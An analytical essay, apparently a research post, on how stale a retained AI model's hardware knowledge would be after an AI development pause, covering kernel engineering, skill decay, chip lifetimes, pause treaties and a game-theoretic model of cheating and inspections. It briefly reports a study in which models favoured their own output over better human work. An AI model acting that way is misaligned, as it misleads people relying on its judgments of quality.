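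Contact with the chip maker may be human engineers' biggest advantage. The leading outside experts on Nvidia's chips talked to Nvidia constantly, and AMD's staff worked alongside Meta's. A retained model's owner could pass such conversations on to it, but a secret project would have none to pass on. Published descriptions are a poor substitute because some are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places FlashAttention-4's polynomial on the Tensor Cores, whereas Zadouri and colleagues run it on ordinary arithmetic units. AMD also warns that several published diagrams of DeepSeek's model put one step in the wrong place. A model that can't ask the designer has to test such claims or find the original code.

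Models are already faster than human engineers wherever a program can check the answer. Meta's engineers wrote down what they had learned about AMD's chips as instructions for agents, and the agents improved over 80% of the dozens of kernels they tried, in about a tenth of the time people would have needed. In one attention kernel, an agent found that many threads were waiting to add to the same memory address, a case its instructions covered. It had each group of threads add up its own results first, which made the kernel 2.3 times as fast and sped up the whole training job by 25%.

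But people had found the underlying problem. They had measured that such additions could be more than ten times slower on AMD's chip than on Nvidia's, because the AMD chip's eight compute dies have to coordinate. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a lesson about a new chip quickly and widely, but it is less clear whether the model would have worked out the lesson alone. The lesson may stay useful after the chip is replaced, since the same remedy made some kernels on Meta's own accelerators about ten times as fast.

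In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This is encouraging for cluster work, where each experiment is expensive and choosing the right one matters most. But the tasks were in AI research, a subject well covered in the model's training data, and the coding agent did the engineering. The study supports the view that models can choose good experiments, but it doesn't show how much of that ability depends on knowing the field.

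*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. On a new chip, an agent with those habits might stop at the first kernel that works. Timing the kernel would expose that mistake, so the finding matters less for kernels than for decisions without an automatic score, such as whether to stop a slightly odd training run. Epoch's tasks didn't involve bringing up hardware. The closest was analysing a data center, where two Claude models matched a contractor, but that is a different skill.

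Models have an advantage in numbers, because an owner can run thousands of copies. FlashAttention-4 has six authors, and two AMD engineers wrote the main changes behind one of the largest gains on the MI355X, so losing a handful of people could set a project back by months. But copies of a model will tend to make the same wrong guesses, and on a cluster they have to share one machine. Extra copies help most with kernels, where models are already quick.

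### What engineers would forget during a pause

Comparing the models with today's engineers overstates human skill, because engineers would also lose some practice during a pause. Staff who serve existing models would keep working with chips, networks and forward passes, but would get little practice with backward passes, optimisers, or running thousands of chips in step for months.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 papers on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which put the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Engineers with ten years' experience would presumably lose less than people who had only taken a course,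 and they would relearn faster than beginners, but few would return at full speed after five years away.

Organisations also lose expertise. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) used the hours Lockheed needed to build each TriStar airliner to estimate that the company lost about 39% of its accumulated production experience a year. At that rate, less than a tenth would remain after five years. The figure may be too high for software, because building aircraft relies on the routines of a large workforce, Lockheed's output rose and fell sharply, and code preserves much of what people learned. Even so, if a tenth of the engineers with experience of frontier training left the field each year, about a third would remain after ten years.

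Written records can fail too, as the United States found when it tried to remake Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads. *Nuclear Weapons* (US Government Accountability Office, 2009) reports that the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. *Fogbank* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2009) adds that the original process had depended on an impurity that the first workers never knew was important. Modern equipment removed the impurity, and the new material failed until investigators worked out why.

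A retained model's weights would not change during the pause, so after ten years the model might be the best remaining source on how people trained models in 2026. It would cover only what was in its training data, and companies publish little about running large clusters. Laboratories could narrow that gap by saving their logs, failed experiments and repair notes while the people who can explain them still work there. But if training had depended on some accidental property of the old machines that nobody noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank, it would be missing from both the archive and the model. Whoever restarted training would have to discover it on a full-sized cluster.

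## Which hardware a retained model would face, and what lower efficiency would cost

A retained model's lack of information about new chips causes problems only if somebody has to train on those chips. One plan for a pause would expand chip production throughout, another would freeze chip designs, and some people would rather destroy the factories. Anyone who kept enough old chips could avoid the problem, which is the main argument for the view that staleness doesn't matter.

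### If chips keep improving

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's recommendation in *AI 2040*, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes in *Introducing Plan A*. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides audit. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and the models spend the next several years working out how to make stronger AI safe. The pause runs from 2035 to 2040 in the scenario, but Rodriguez and Cox note that it could continue indefinitely if the safety problems were not solved.

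In the scenario, businesses keep using AI throughout, and chip production rises sharply. A dividend tied to computing power pays each American $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project says it wants progress to come mostly from more computing power and only a little from better algorithms.

At the pace of recent years, Nvidia would introduce about three new architectures and one or two new matrix instructions in five years. With huge numbers of expert-level AIs available to design chips, there could be more. A model from 2035 would therefore face plenty of unfamiliar hardware by 2040, but one generation at a time. Its copies would have to run on each new chip as it came out, so somebody would write the kernels, fix the faults and save the notes.

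Models would do most of this engineering work. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario, so civilian use would keep the documents current without keeping many human engineers in practice. Skill at large training runs might survive too. Plan A's ceiling applies to what a model can do, so companies could presumably keep training replacement models up to the ceiling on new chips. If they did, the newest hardware would be almost entirely familiar to whoever lifted the pause.

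A secret project, by contrast, would have to use chips that the inspectors had missed. Alexander's summary puts these at about 1.5% of the chips that exist when the deal begins, and reports an estimate that a project of that size would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous AI. Those chips would be older than the retained model, so its training data would cover them well. A secret project, the most likely way to cheat under Plan A, would therefore gain almost nothing from a model with newer training data.

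Both sides could also end up back on old hardware if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a reversible deal with "mutually assured chip destruction", in which each country's new data centers would be destroyed if racing resumed. Both countries would then restart with whatever chips they had in reserve.

### If governments freeze or dismantle chip making

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes nearly the opposite approach, restricting research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Factories may keep producing existing chip designs where inspectors can monitor them, and customers may keep using old models. The governing council may cap yearly chip output at enough to replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion".

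Little about such chips would be new to a retained model, mainly whatever inspectors had added. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could limit the bandwidth between chips, the speed of the arithmetic and its numerical precision, and fit devices that can switch a chip off remotely. Training needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables alone can keep a data center from training. Anyone who broke the agreement would have to replace the network and remove the devices before testing a single large run. Most of that work is manual, so a newer model wouldn't shorten it much.

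Under these rules, chips would hardly change, so manuals would stay accurate, although people would gradually lose their experience of frontier training. The draft also forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research, which could include better ways to train large models, so little new writing about training them would appear. A retained model's knowledge from before the pause might still be among the best available.

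Plan S, an alternative that the AI Futures Project also takes seriously, would halt AI progress for decades. One reader of *AI 2040* suggested also destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that print the circuits, and dispersing the teams so that their shared knowledge disappears. The reader guessed that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project called the proposal a variant of Plan S and thought it might be at least as good as Plan A. MIRI's draft rejects the idea as too costly but also estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

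A few months of relearning hardly matters next to a delay of that length. The first chips from a rebuilt industry would probably also resemble old ones, since engineers would start from the designs they still had. A retained model would keep whatever the scattered teams had published, but it would be a partial substitute for them at best. Chip factories depend on a great deal of unpublished practice, the kind of knowledge that was missing from the records of Fogbank.

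The AI Futures Project's main worry about dismantling is secret projects. It argues that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give a secret project little advantage in Plan A, where everybody has far more, but might be enough to win in a world that had given up its chips. The secret project, too, would be using hardware from before the pause, and its problem would be keeping that hardware working.

### How long old chips would last

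There is little good evidence on how long accelerators last. MIRI's draft says their life cycle is "typically only a few years" but gives no data. The reader who proposed dismantling the industry had the impression that GPUs mostly break after about five years, and also gave no source. Both estimates may reflect how long owners find a chip worth running, which can be much shorter than how long it works.

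Owners normally retire working chips because newer ones do more arithmetic for the same electricity, but lately they have had less reason to. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that renting Nvidia's H100 cost more in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier, because rising demand had more than offset the usual fall in the price of computing. A cap on production would make old chips even more valuable, so owners would repair them and run them for longer.

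When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unplanned faults stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, and more than half of them came from the accelerators or their memory. At that rate, a hundred chips would have roughly nine such faults a year. Many of the chips would have worked again after a restart, so presumably fewer failed permanently, although older chips may fail more often.

Suppose that 9% of chips fail permanently each year, a pessimistic rate for young chips, and that nobody replaces them. Of 100,000 chips, about 62,000 would be left after five years and 39,000 after ten. The run of $10^{26}$ operations that took 29 days on all 100,000 would then take 46 days after five years and 74 days after ten, so wear at that rate would slow a restart but not prevent it.

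The rest of the data center ages as well. A cluster needs switches, cables, cooling pumps and power supplies, and an owner may not be able to buy matching parts ten years later. MIRI's draft would make repairs harder for lawful owners by forbidding them to salvage parts from broken chips without authorisation, a rule that a secret project would ignore.

Old software should be easier to keep. Nvidia supported Volta in new versions of CUDA for about eight years, and when it drops support for a chip, the old versions still work on it. Someone who saves the whole software stack, including the driver, compiler, libraries and operating system, can keep running the same programs. The weak point is the ordinary computer that hosts the accelerators, because its replacement may not run a ten-year-old operating system.

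A frozen software stack also suits a retained model, since models do best with the library versions most common in their training data. If the owner picked versions a year or two older than the model's training cutoff, the model would probably write better code for them than for current versions.

| Situation | What the model has not seen | What keeps knowledge current |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Several generations of chips | Models work on every new chip; most people leave the field |
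| MIRI's draft | Inspectors' devices and slower networks | Designs barely change; practice at large training runs fades |
| Factories dismantled | Little, until someone rebuilds the industry | Archives, and the model itself |
| Chips kept from before the pause | Nothing, if the software survives | Saved software and a stock of spare parts |

Only Plan A would expose the model to much new hardware, and it would also give the model the most help in learning to use it. A mixture of the plans would be harder. Chips might improve for years under a pause that allowed business use but no large training runs, and a project might then have to train on the newest chips because it had no others. The effect of low efficiency is worth calculating because of that case.

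### When a badly used new chip still wins

Take an old chip that a retained model can run at 40% of its peak speed, a fair figure given that MIRI's draft calls 50% on H100s "realistic but optimistic". A new chip has four times the peak, but the model's code reaches only 15% on it. The new chip then delivers

$$\frac{4 \times 0.15}{1 \times 0.40} = 1.5$$

times as much useful arithmetic. The two break even when the new chip runs at 10%. On 100,000 chips, the 29-day run would take 19 days on the new ones, despite the wasted capacity.

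At 40% utilisation, the new chips would finish in about seven days. Lower utilisation would add twelve days, which on 100,000 accelerators would cost about $43 million at $1.48 per chip-hour, SemiAnalysis's estimate for AMD's MI355X. A newer chip would cost more per hour, but an owner of 100,000 of them could probably afford the difference.

The break-even point falls as the new hardware gets faster or more plentiful. At eight times the old peak speed, it is 5%. If total computing power doubled every year of a five-year pause, as Plan A's cap on economic growth might roughly allow, the new stock would have 32 times the old peak speed. The break-even point would then be 1.25%, and a model would have to program the chips extremely badly to fall below it.

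Several changes to the example reverse the result:

- **The extra speed is in the wrong number format.** Nvidia's recent gains are mostly in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. If the new chip is only twice as fast at the 16-bit arithmetic that the model knows how to train with, break-even rises to 20%. At 15% the new chip is slower than the old one.
- **There are few new chips.** A project with a third as many new chips as old ones needs 30% utilisation to match them.
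- **The software can't connect them.** If it can join only a tenth of the new chips into one run, they would need 100% utilisation just to draw level. AMD's trouble in 2026 with spreading a large model over many MI455X chips suggests that this is a realistic way to fail.
- **Bring-up takes too long.** The new chips save less than ten days on the 29-day run, so a month of preparation leaves the project worse off than if it had started at once on the old ones. On a run ten times as large they save 96 days, and the month pays for itself.
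- **Wrong answers ruin the run.** Suppose that a hidden fault on the new chips spoils each attempt with probability $q$ and nobody notices until the end. The expected time is then $19.3/(1-q)$ days, which passes 29 days when $q$ exceeds one in three.

Poor kernels are the least worrying of these, because models can measure and improve kernels quickly. Stale knowledge is a serious constraint when it concerns the network, when it leads to hidden numerical errors, or when a deadline is too close for any preparation. A project can avoid most of these problems by using its old chips. If it has none, it must accept a delay, whose effect depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

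### Gan's clock for a pause agreement

Gan models two countries that have both paused training, one six months ahead of the other. If the follower secretly resumes training, it needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader. Catching up takes longer than the original six-month lead because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source disappears as the gap closes.

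Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore takes less time to catch up, even though neither country's models have improved. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year later, and 5.74 months if it starts two years later.

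The next step is to ask when cheating pays. In the paper's units, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers in time. If inspectors would uncover cheating at a rate of $m$ times a month, and a discovery is still useful for $w$ months, the cheat gets caught in time with probability $1-e^{-mw}$. Caught, it gets only the value of a race. Cheating stops being attractive when

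$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an $m$ above about 0.056. The minimum $m$ that deters cheating reaches this limit when the follower's catch-up time, $w$, falls to 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. After that, inspections strict enough to deter cheating would take more from each side's payoff than cooperation adds. Even at the limit, inspectors catch only about 32% of cheats in time, which makes cheating unprofitable on average but would hardly reassure a cautious government.

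Gan also includes an implementation delay, the time a country needs to restart its own program after it learns of the cheating. This delay shortens the response window by the same amount. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 with a one-month delay and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

A stale model could lengthen that delay, but it could equally slow the cheat, a case Gan's paper doesn't consider. The table shows the last month in which cooperation holds. It is an illustration calculated from Gan's equations and published catch-up times, and only the first row and the 14.8 are results from the paper. Three days is Anthropic's figure for one job on AMD's chip, twelve months is the top of Anthropic's range for traditional methods, and one month is an arbitrary value in between.

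| Time to relearn the hardware | Only the responding country needs it | Only the cheat needs it | Both need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Three days | 18.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |
| One month | 14.8 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Twelve months | Never holds | No cut-off | 6.9 |

If the responding country needs 12 months to restart, it would need to start with nearly 19 months of warning, but it has only 12. It could never answer a secret advance in time, so the agreement would fail from the first day. If only the cheating country needs 12 months, the window never drops below a year. If both countries face the same delay, the cut-off moves forward by the length of that delay, because computing power keeps growing while they relearn.

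The column for the responding country matters most. A country that cheats chooses when to start, so it can relearn the hardware beforehand, perhaps under cover of lawful work on serving old models, but the responding country has to restart training when it learns of the cheating.

Low utilisation has a milder effect than outright delay. Gan calculates that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Since research speed rises with the square root of computing power, this is the same as utilisation falling from 40% to 22.5%. Losing almost half the useful computing power therefore adds only six weeks, mainly because this follower gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas.

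A rival that relied on its own research would lose more. By Gan's formula, a rival that is six months behind the leader and has the same computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. If its utilisation fell from 40% to 10%, it would need 8.0 months, and an agreement that was impossible before would become possible for about three months, until growth in computing power offset the gain. Growth would offset any fixed loss of efficiency in the same way. A fourfold loss cancels two doublings of computing power, or a year of growth at Gan's assumed rate.

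### How much weight the dates can bear

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the values of cooperating, racing and cheating for illustration, and says the stakes behind them are not based on evidence. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the cut-off from month 18.9 to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These changes are larger than most of the staleness effects in the table.

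The assumption that computing power doubles every six months looks fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Under Gan's simple formula for two equally capable countries, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead would be decisive. With a nine-month doubling time, it lasts until month 17.1.

The paper also assumes that the follower succeeds once it passes the frozen leader. But in the same calibration, a leader that waits for its scheduled restart after 36 months still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. The clock matters only if a temporary lead is worth having, for example because one country could use it to attack or coerce the other.

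Even so, one comparison in the model doesn't depend on the exact values. If computing power stopped growing when the pause began, the catch-up time would stay fixed at something over 12 months. The production limits in MIRI's draft would nearly stop that growth, whereas Plan A expands computing power on purpose and needs cheaper monitoring or faster responses to compensate. Limits on chips would directly achieve what planners might hope to get from models going out of date, and inspectors can count chips.

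### Which mistake is more dangerous

Someone designing a pause could overestimate the time available to respond to a cheat by counting on staleness to slow it. In month 24 of Gan's example, a planner who expected a secret project to spend a year relearning how to use its hardware would believe there was more than a year to respond. If the project had old chips, or had already done the work, there would be only 5.74 months. Inspections designed for the longer period would often find the project after it had overtaken the leader.

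The planner could also ignore staleness at home. A government that assumed it could restart at once would expect the agreement to hold until month 18.9. If its engineers and models needed a month, the agreement would become unstable in month 14.8 without anyone noticing. This mistake is easier to make, because a country with plenty of new chips and good models will look ready to restart.

Underrating a cheater's model or one's own restart delay makes a pause seem safer than it is, while overrating either mostly wastes money on monitoring. If that extra cost didn't cause the agreement to fail, the cautious approach would be to assume that a cheater's model is fully current and, until somebody has tested a restart, that one's own would be slow.

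Testing it at full scale would need a provision in the treaty. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40%, would pass the $10^{22}$ operations that MIRI's draft allows without permission in about four minutes. With the inspectors' approval, the same cluster could train a new model for almost seven hours before reaching the level that the draft bans outright. A run of that length would show whether the network and the kernels worked together on new hardware, but it would miss numerical faults that take days to appear. Joint drills of this kind would also give a potential cheat some practice. That risk may be worth accepting, because in the table above an agreement lasts longer when both sides can restart at once than when both need a month.
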